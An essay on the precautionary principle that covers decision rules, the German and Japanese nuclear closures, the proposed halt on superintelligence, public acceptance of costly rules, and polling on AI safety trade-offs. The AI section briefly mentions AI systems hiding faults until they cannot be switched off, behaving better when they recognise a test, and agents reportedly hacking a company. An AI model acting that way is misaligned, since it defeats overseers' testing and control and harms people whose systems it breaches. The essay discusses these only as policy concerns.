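- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Under these conditions, someone who can rule out a disaster of unknown probability with little sacrifice should do so. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy, because several quite different rules would lead to the same choice. Real policy usually involves a serious sacrifice, and the rules then lead to different choices.

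The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1997) gave the example of a dying lake. Treating the lake with iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary, or may fail, but the treatment harms land animals in every case. He scored the lake's death at −12 and the harm to land animals at −5.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | −5 | −5 | −17 |
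| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, since its worst outcome is −12 and the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, the better choice is the one that minimises the most a person could lose by choosing wrongly. That loss is at most 5 points for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so treatment is better under this rule. Each rule has supporters who consider it the proper form of precaution.

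### Steel's requirements

Steel aims to answer Sunstein without restricting precaution to easy cases. In his view, a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

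One possible rule is to ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. This rule is inconsistent if banning a new pesticide might cause a famine, because it then prohibits the ban as well. A milder rule is to replace an activity with a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence that the activity causes irreversible harm. If there is such evidence against the pesticide but only speculation about famine, the milder rule supports a substitute without also prohibiting it. People can therefore adjust the standard of evidence until the rule gives usable advice.

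Anyone who accepts some trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary benefits has to overlook some small risks. Stefánsson proved that two natural ways of doing this conflict with plausible conditions on rational choice. Suppose a regulator overlooks tiny increases in risk and approves 100 useful updates to an AI model, each of which raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each version to the one before it but would reject the last version if she compared it directly with the original, since its risk is a full percentage point higher.

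If the regulator instead ignores any risk below 1 in 1,000, she can approve 20 products that each carry a risk of 1 in 2,000, although their combined risk is about 1%. To avoid this, she would have to assess all products at once, which Stefánsson considers infeasible. Steel thinks the proofs show which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must give up. They also give a regulator a reason to keep a running total of the risks she has accepted.

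### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Japan took its reactors out of service one after another, and by May 2012 none was running.

To estimate the effect in Germany, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2019. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the model predicted each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the additional coal smoke shortened lives.

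The estimated cost of Germany's nuclear closures has fallen since it was first published. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) put it at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that paper's figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year. Jarvis's doctoral dissertation, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation* (2020), lowered the cost to about €3 billion, within a range of €1 billion to €8 billion that depends on the value placed on avoiding damage to health and on whether the closures sped up the building of wind and solar power. In the published article, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) gave €3 billion to €8 billion. The 1,100 figure calls for some caution because it comes from the version with the highest cost estimate.

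Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and four had released large amounts of radiation, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, about one per 3,600 reactor-years, the eight reactors that Germany shut in 2011 had a combined chance of about 0.2% a year of such a release. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €180 billion, so the closures avoided an expected loss of roughly €0.4 billion a year. An accident in Germany would have to cost about €1.4 trillion for the avoided loss to match even a €3 billion yearly cost.

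Four reactors are a small sample, and the calculation leaves out nuclear waste. Supporters of the closures can also argue that Germany chose to keep burning coal and could have closed coal plants first. That is a fair criticism of German energy policy, but it doesn't make the nuclear closures a good way to save lives while the coal plants were running.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect of higher electricity prices in Japan in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Power companies that had relied more on nuclear plants raised their prices more, by up to 38%, as they switched to imported fuel. In regions where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of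 the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later attributed most of the fall in electricity use to government campaigns to save power, and found that the campaigns increased deaths mainly on very hot days. The two studies differ on the mechanism, but both suggest that the shortage of nuclear power led to deaths.

Neidell and colleagues compared their estimate of 1,280 deaths with an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the accident itself, most of them connected with the evacuation. The more relevant comparison is with the deaths that closing other reactors could be expected to prevent in future accidents, since the closures couldn't undo the one that had already happened. In 2011 nobody knew whether Japan's other reactors had similar weaknesses, so the government had good reason to stop and inspect them. Like the owner's year of research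 in the forest, inspections provide new information, and the case for keeping a reactor shut weakens once inspectors have found it sound. Reactors began to restart under stricter rules in 2015.

Germany's permanent reactor closures are hard to defend under Gardiner's conditions, because decades of operation allow at least a rough estimate of the risk, and the cautious option didn't guarantee an acceptable result. The closures also fail Steel's consistency test wherever coal replaced the lost power, since any rule strict enough to close a reactor on the evidence of 2011 would also count against burning more coal. Replacing the reactors with wind power could have passed that test.

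### Halting AI until someone shows it is safe

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. This is a strong precautionary rule because it puts the burden of proof on developers. Many Americans chose a similar option in the institute's own survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

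In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a halt. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote, according to WPXI. So he accepts that a sufficiently dangerous technology should be stopped, but disagrees with supporters of a halt about whether AI is that dangerous.

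Supporters disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Some say that nobody can estimate the probability, which is the usual basis for precaution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would very likely cause catastrophe. If they are right, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours a halt. Opponents who put the risk well below 1% can reject both views, but they too have no accident records to support their estimate.

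Extinction would be irreversible, but people disagree about whether developers would get warnings first. If AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, people can correct them along the way, as engineers did with aircraft. Supporters of a halt reply that a capable system might hide its faults until nobody could switch it off. They also have a strong argument in that a government can lift a halt later. But a country that loses its lead may not get it back, and if chip production continues during a halt, computing power could build up and make progress more sudden afterwards.

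A halt would sacrifice benefits, above all by delaying medical treatments, and this conflicts with Gardiner's condition that people care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. A healthy 30-year-old may meet that condition, but someone with incurable cancer doesn't. Supporters can reduce the loss by narrowing the ban. The institute's proposal covers only superintelligence, so companies could still develop specialised drug-design systems. How much this would reduce the loss depends on whether the most valuable discoveries need more general systems.

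Whether others would stop too matters most for the worst-case argument. If every country stopped and could check that the rest had, the halt would remove the danger for as long as it lasted. If only the United States stopped, someone else could still cause the catastrophe, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without the halt, and maximin would give no reason to prefer it. A halt by one country might still lower the risk by easing the race, or raise it by leaving the lead to a less careful developer.

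Amodei estimates in the WPXI report that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American halt lasting until there was scientific agreement could easily outlast that lead. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international agreement. They think governments could enforce it by monitoring the advanced chips that large AI models need, which few companies can make. Opponents doubt that rival governments would sign or keep such an agreement.

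Supporters also have to say what evidence would show that AI is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, it must pass about 3,000 trials without a failure, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. The trials would have to resemble real use, and a system that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Nobody can test a catastrophe on a small scale, as a drug company tests a medicine on a few hundred volunteers. If developers are not allowed to build the system, the evidence has to come from weaker systems and from theory, and it may never satisfy a strict standard.

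A ban on anything that might cause irreversible harm fails Steel's consistency test when applied to AI, because it would also forbid halting AI development. A halt might cause such harm too, for example by helping a dictatorship gain lasting control of the technology. A rule that demands more evidence could support a halt if the evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe is clearly stronger than the evidence that a halt would. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how the evidence for these two risks compares.

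Amodei's alternative, according to WPXI, is to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is also a precautionary rule, since a developer would have to stop before anyone had proved harm. It would have fewer drawbacks than a general halt because it applies only at the thresholds, so by Steel's efficiency requirement it is preferable if it protects people equally well. It can do so only if testers can recognise a dangerous model before it does damage.

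## How costly safety rules in other fields gained or lost public support

A government can have good reasons for a precautionary rule and still lose it because people won't accept its costs. Surveys taken before and after several costly rules took effect show how public opinion of them changed.

### What acceptance means

The public accepts a rule when most people are willing to keep it in force while they bear its cost, even if they dislike it. Agreement in a poll is weaker evidence of acceptance, because people who favour a rule that doesn't exist yet haven't borne its cost. Compliance only means that people obey, perhaps to avoid a fine. For example, drivers in the Swedish city of Gothenburg have paid since 2013 to cross a ring of cameras around the centre. In a 2014 referendum, at least 55% of voters wanted to abolish the charge, according to Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish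 Congestion Charges* (2018), but the result wasn't binding and drivers went on paying. Trust is a belief about the people who make or enforce a rule, so a resident can trust her city's engineers and still vote against their plan.

### What predicts support for a costly rule

The broadest evidence comes from climate policy. A meta-analysis pooled 89 datasets from 33 countries to find which factors correlate with support for climate taxes and laws. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect one.

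| Belief or characteristic | Correlation with support |
|---|---|
| The rule is fair | 0.65 |
| The rule works | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Perceived risk from climate change | 0.31 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of climate change | 0.14 |
| Higher income | 0.04 |

Perceived risk predicted support only about half as well as perceived fairness did. Someone can fear climate change and still oppose a tax she considers unjust or useless. If the same holds for AI, knowing how dangerous people think AI is won't be enough to predict whether they will accept a particular rule.

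Support for a policy correlated much more strongly with the belief that it shared costs and benefits fairly across society (0.73) than with the belief that it was fair to the respondent personally (0.17). It also correlated more strongly with trust in the agencies that carry out the policy (0.43) than with trust in politicians (0.21). Perceived fairness and effectiveness were more closely linked to support for regulations than for taxes, which is relevant to AI because most proposed safety rules are regulations.

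These correlations don't show what causes support. In *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, an article from Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Börjesson describes a feedback loop in which people who like a charge become more likely to believe it works, and people who believe it works come to like it. The meta-analysis also had no separate measure of personal cost, but surveys from Stockholm tracked how much people paid and followed opinion for seven years.

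### Stockholm's congestion charge

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The party broke that promise because it needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge in return. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, but it took place only after the trial. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, considers this timing crucial.

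*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes a seven-month trial that began in January 2006. Drivers paid the equivalent of €1 to €2 each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. In September 2006, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it returned permanently in August 2007.

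| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planning | 43% |
| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

The percentages leave out undecided respondents. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson found that this made little difference.

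### Why support rose

The number of people who thought the charge reduced congestion grew too little to explain the rise in support, although commentators usually credit the shorter queues. These people were more supportive than others in every survey, but by 2010 and 2011 belief in the benefits had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, the share of supporters more than tripled from its lowest point.

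Perhaps the trial caused less disruption than people had feared. Many had expected overcrowded trains, jammed ring roads and technical failures, but these problems didn't appear. Drivers also adapted more easily than they realised. Their answers implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5% to 10%, but private car traffic had fallen by about 30%. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2008) argues that opinion changed because experience taught people how the charge affected their own well-being. That could explain why support among the drivers who paid most often rose from 15% to 53%. This explanation is less convincing for people without cars, who had little to fear from the charge but whose support fell and rose in the same way.

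Another explanation is that people tend to favour whatever arrangement is already in place. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and concluded that this was the main cause. Prospect theory offers a reason for this preference. The charge was a loss compared with free roads before the trial, but afterwards abolishing it would have meant losing the faster roads.

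Acceptance of the status quo can account for the change among people who don't drive or who see no benefit. But Hess and Börjesson reached it largely by ruling out other explanations, so it is more a description of the pattern than an explanation. By 2007, the referendum had also given the charge democratic legitimacy, and politicians had promised the revenue to a new bypass, which Eliasson thinks made motorists feel less under attack. Data from Stockholm alone can't separate the effects of these changes from habit.

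People also remembered their own change of mind poorly. The share of all respondents who intended to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006, but in a 2007 survey, only 13% remembered becoming more positive over that period.

Support had passed 70% by 2013, but it fell to 60% after the authorities raised the peak charge by 75% in January 2016 and extended it to an existing bypass. Support also fell in Gothenburg after its charge rose in 2015. Börjesson suggests that drivers noticed little improvement in return for the higher charges and came to see them as just another tax. She recommends holding a trial first, avoiding a referendum just before the charge starts, and then changing the system as little as possible.

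Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) analysed Swedish registry data and found both cities' charges weakly regressive, meaning that they take a slightly larger share of income from people who earn less. Support in Stockholm still reached two thirds, so a rule can win acceptance without being fair by that measure.

### New York's smaller change

New York began charging most cars $9 a day to enter the southern half of Manhattan in January 2025. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed people in the New York City area and upstate before the charge and a month after it began. Support rose only from 38% to 41%, but opposition fell from 41% to 33%.

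People whose commutes had become faster noticed the improvement but were no more likely than others to increase their support. Evidence about the city as a whole had more influence. In a randomised experiment, opponents who learned that driving times on a route had fallen became 9 percentage points more likely to support the charge, while supporters who learned of a route where times had risen became 10 points less likely to. Almost none of them travelled on those routes.

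This result complicates the lesson from Stockholm, where support for the charge grew even though belief that it worked did not grow much. Clear evidence can evidently change people's minds, at least while they take a survey, even if most of the increase in support in Stockholm had other causes.

### The French carbon tax

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. In late 2018, with fuel prices already high, "yellow vest" protesters blocked roads across the country, and the government abandoned the increases.

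A few months later, Douenne and Fabre asked more than 3,000 people about a different version of the tax (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). It would add €50 per tonne, or about 11 cents per litre of petrol, and the government would return all the money by paying every adult €110 a year. A couple's €220 would cover the added tax on 2,000 litres of petrol. Because richer households burn more fuel, most people would get back more than they paid.

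| | Share |
|---|---|
| Households that would gain, estimated from spending data | 70% |
| Respondents who thought their household would gain | 14% |
| Respondents who thought poorer households would gain | 20% |
| Respondents who thought the tax would work against pollution and climate change | 17% |
| Respondents who approved of it | 10% |

Douenne and Fabre tested whether these beliefs caused the opposition by randomly varying whether otherwise similar people would qualify for the payment and whether they learned that scientists consider carbon taxes effective. Becoming convinced that they would gain made people about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and becoming convinced that it would work made them about 40 points more likely to support it.

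Few people were convinced, however. Respondents accepted bad news about the tax and tended to dismiss good news, especially if they already opposed it. In an earlier version of the study, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), Douenne and Fabre estimated that a majority would support the tax if people had correct beliefs about their own losses and its effects on the poor and the environment, but that providing information would persuade only a small minority.

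The survey doesn't show that the protesters had misjudged the tax they opposed. The real tax paid no such dividend, and many households did lose money from it. That recent experience gave people some reason to doubt a promise of repayment. The timing also mattered, since about half of the population accepted an unspecified tax increase in polls taken before and after the protests.

France had taxed carbon for nearly five years by then, so familiarity alone doesn't produce acceptance. Unlike Stockholm's charge in its first decade, the tax kept rising, so people had a new loss to resent before they had got used to the last one. The French also had no trial or referendum, and they didn't get shorter traffic queues in return for paying.

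### Smoking bans and seat belts

In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in almost all indoor workplaces, including pubs. The Canadian psychologist Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers, who bore most of the inconvenience, shortly before the ban and again about nine months after it began.

| Place | Smokers in favour of a total ban, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 43% | 67% |
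| Restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Pubs | 13% | 46% |

After the change, 83% of the smokers called the law a good or very good thing, though fewer than half wanted a total ban in pubs. Many evidently accepted the law while disliking part of it.

The smoking ban was mainly meant to protect staff from heart disease and cancer. Customers couldn't see the illnesses it prevented, but they could see and smell the difference in the air at once, which probably made the rule easier to accept.

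A driver who wears a seat belt and never crashes gets no sign that it was worth the trouble. In January 1983, Britain began requiring people in front seats to wear belts, at first for three years. The statisticians James Durbin and Andrew Harvey analysed the casualty records and found that deaths and serious injuries among people in front seats fell by roughly a quarter. Parliament made the law permanent in 1986. Nobody could say which people the law had saved, but crashes were common enough for the overall effect to show up in the statistics.

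### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved computer memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, a program that read "00" as 1900 could calculate that a woman born in 1970 was minus 70 years old. Companies and governments spent years finding and repairing such faults, which the US Department of Commerce estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. When the date came, air travel, banking and electricity supplies continued.

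Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the year 2000 computer repairs, regards them as a success. Engineers found serious faults, and some they missed caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) thinks much of the money was wasted. Countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had little trouble, and he argues that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

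The quiet New Year fits both accounts, but other evidence could help decide between them. An engineer can copy an unrepaired system, set the copy's clock forward and see what fails. If such tests showed that repairs removed 95% of serious faults, and that the remaining 5% caused 10 serious failures, there would have been about 200 serious failures without the repairs.

Comparisons between organisations are useful only if the organisations are alike. A country that made few repairs may have depended less on computers, or have used software that American companies had already repaired. A better test would compare firms with the same equipment and software, only some of which made repairs.

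Both men could also be right about different machines. Suppose a company has 1,000 devices, of which 10 will fail. Checking them all costs $1,000 each, or $1 million. If the company waits, it pays $5,000 to repair each failed device and suffers some harm $h$ from each failure. The two choices cost the same when

$$10 \times (\$5{,}000 + h) = \$1{,}000{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad h = \$95{,}000$$

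A failed payment system may do far more harm than a broken ticket machine, so a sensible programme would have checked the payment systems and left the ticket machines alone. Judging the $100 billion as a whole obscures that difference. Any judgement also has to allow for the fact that nobody in 1998 could be sure which devices would fail.

### When these cases carry over to AI rules

Drivers could see shorter queues and smokers could see clear air, but a rule that prevents an AI catastrophe has no comparable visible result. Such a rule is more likely to win acceptance as the Irish ban did if it also brings a benefit that people notice, such as fewer scams. Statistics could also show that rules against common harms work, as they did for the seat-belt law, but for harms that have never happened, there are no earlier figures to compare with.

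Support for Stockholm's congestion charges grew even among people who saw no benefit, and people might get used to mandatory tests before an AI model's release in the same way. But the Swedish charges lost support when the authorities changed them, and AI rules may need frequent changes to keep up with new models. Announcing the changes in advance may not be enough to keep support, since France announced its fuel tax increases years ahead and still faced protests.

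The public may object less to the cost of a testing rule than drivers did to the charge, which they paid themselves and saw on a bill. For most people, a testing rule would mean only a later release or a slightly higher price. Douenne and Fabre found that the French preferred standards and subsidies to taxes, perhaps because the costs of standards and subsidies are harder to see. The companies would see the cost of a testing rule clearly, though, and a few large companies can organise against a rule more easily than a million drivers can.

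People would also learn less from a trial of an AI rule than they did from Stockholm's trial, because seven months without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the rule worked. The regulator could still publish what testers had found, such as a model that gave working instructions for a weapon until its developer fixed it. This would resemble setting a copied computer's clock forward to see what would fail. Yang's experiment suggests that such findings could persuade some opponents, but the French survey suggests that many would dismiss them.

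The Year 2000 repairs also had a deadline, after which most of the spending could stop, whereas an AI testing rule would cost money for as long as it stayed in force.

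## What the public says when AI safety has a price

Most Americans want more regulation of AI when pollsters don't mention its cost. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. People can answer that question without considering what they would give up. Other pollsters have included a cost or a competing goal in the question, and their results are a better guide to what people might accept.

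### Safety or speed

In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, asked US adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The rules were the choice of 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

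The question stated a drawback for each option, which makes it fairer than most. But it combined AI safety with data security, so someone who only wanted companies to protect her medical records would also have chosen the rules. The United States had few binding federal rules on AI safety, but the word "maintain" suggested that the rules already existed, and people tend to favour whatever is already in place.

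Quinnipiac University got a similar result when it surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. Two months earlier, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% put safety before innovation. A large majority also wanted AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development. The questions were worded too differently from Gallup's to show whether the hack changed public opinion.

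Many of these people may already want AI to slow down, and so may not regard slower development as a cost. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In a survey of 2,140 adults the same week by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

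Pollsters could ask a harder question by naming a benefit that people want. For example, they could ask whether people would still want a safety rule if it delayed new medical treatments by a year. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey about AI's expected effect on 13 areas of life, medical research was the only area in which more people expected a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%).

### Safety or a lead over China

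In the Gallup poll, 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose the safety rules, at least 59% must have given both answers (80 + 79 − 100). In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of the sample wanted that and also put safety before innovation. People can consistently want both if they think the rules would slow AI development only a little, or if they expect China to slow down too. But these answers don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

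Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic campaigns, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

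In the April question, losing the lead was only a possibility, so a voter who thought it unlikely could choose strict rules without expecting to give up much. Losing the lead could also mean that Chinese chatbots are slightly better for a few months, or that China gains a lasting military advantage. People who would accept the first may well refuse the second.

Rivalry with China can also count in favour of a safety measure. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation, asked voters about mandatory cybersecurity requirements for AI companies. In the question, supporters wanted to protect vital systems from adversaries like China, while opponents called the requirements burdensome regulation that would deter innovation and make AI harder for everyone to use. AIPI (2025) reports that 64% sided with the supporters, with no difference between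 Democrats and Republicans. So the effect of the China argument may depend on whether people think a rule protects American technology or holds it back.

### Slowing down without stopping

Few Americans want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, reports that people would rather slow development down. Most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. In the Quinnipiac poll, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI to understand its risks better. That figure combines the two policies, but the CBS result suggests that most of these people meant slowing.

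Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. In most questions, respondents had to choose between two policies.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
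| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centre | Data centre without AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Data centre with AI guardrails | No local data centre | 47% | 38% |

The proposed ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when they could have mandatory standards instead. Citing the 63% as support for halting AI would be misleading, because most of those people evidently wanted some regulation and the ban was the only kind offered.

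The 78% support for mandatory standards has a similar weakness. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few people want no rules, so this result is weak evidence of how strict people want them to be. The choice between safety review and AI's opportunities comes closer to a real trade-off, and respondents still favored safety by 50 points.

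In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, but only 21% preferred a similar ban to standards. The ban differs in that it covers AI more powerful than today's, which need not be smarter than humans. But people could also agree with the statement without giving anything up, while choosing the ban meant turning down another policy.

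### After hearing the case against a rule

People might abandon a safety rule once its opponents explain what it costs. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested a version of this idea with 1,202 American adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025, and published the results in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule would require tests of new AI programs, run by the government or an independent body, before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover for a medical treatment. A program that failed couldn't go into general use.

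Respondents read ten arguments, alternately for and against the rule, and rated how convincing each one was. One opposing argument was that the rule would slow development, that AI businesses would pass their costs on to consumers, and that people could lose many of AI's benefits. Sixty percent found this argument at least somewhat convincing, but after reading all ten, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it. So at least 39% of the sample found this argument convincing and still favoured the rule.

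The opposing argument that convinced the most people (69%) was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. Because this objection is about government rather than money, a regulator whom people consider impartial may make a rule more popular than cutting its cost would.

The researchers didn't ask for a vote before presenting the arguments, so support may have been even higher beforehand. Only 70% rated the rule as better than "just tolerable", so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who rated it no higher than that. Independents were less supportive (63%) than Republicans (84%) or Democrats (81%), and had heard less about AI.

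The rule also addressed harms that have already happened. One argument for it was that a program had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and 84% found this convincing. Supporters of a rule against a catastrophe that has never occurred could not cite such a case.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how each feature affects their choices.

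Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one from each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. Before each set of three, participants read a short text that gave similar space to benefits and risks.

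People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features made a difference of only about 3 points each. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. If the whole gap comes from the remaining 57%, then in those pairs it was

$$\frac{0.12}{0.57} \approx 0.21$$

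so the safety proposal won by roughly 60% to 40%.

This margin is much narrower than the 80% to 9% in Gallup's poll. One reason may be that Gallup's alternative meant fewer rules, while both proposals in the experiment were regulations. People could also choose an innovation proposal because they liked its other features. Careless answers would narrow the margin too, and 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed.

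The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil and South Africa. In China the result leaned towards safety but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072). If people there had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country surveyed that AI requires regulation, so they don't seem hostile to rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may give economic growth more weight.

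India's preference for safety was modest, and its statistical significance depends on how responses are weighted. The survey reached few Indians with little education, so the researchers counted some of them up to 17 times as heavily as the average respondent. The main article reports a preference for safety in India, but the supplement describes the weighted result as just short of significance. Without the weights, the preference is significant in both India and China.

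People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. But general support for regulating AI rose with education and income. In the Maryland study, too, 93% of people with postgraduate degrees favoured testing, compared with 75% of those with no education beyond high school. Educated and prosperous people may want regulation at least as much as everyone else but care more about its effect on innovation.

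### Costs without amounts

The questions described so far leave out the size of the cost. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or ten years, and people who would accept a week might refuse ten years. The invented figures below describe two publics that would give identical poll results if everyone imagined a cost of $1 a month.

| Extra cost per household | Public A supports the rule | Public B supports the rule |
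|---|---|---|
| $1 a month | 80% | 80% |
| $10 a month | 74% | 45% |
| $50 a month | 60% | 12% |

A government could charge Public A $50 a month and keep majority support, but with Public B it would lose that support before the charge reached $10. A politician can't tell from any existing poll on AI safety and speed which of these publics she faces.

Most of the stated costs also fall on AI companies and their shareholders, so respondents may never notice them. The Maryland study did mention higher prices for consumers but gave no amount. When French people learned exactly how much a carbon tax would add to the price of petrol, few approved of it, but this was partly because they doubted they would get the promised repayment. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge also fell as its start approached.

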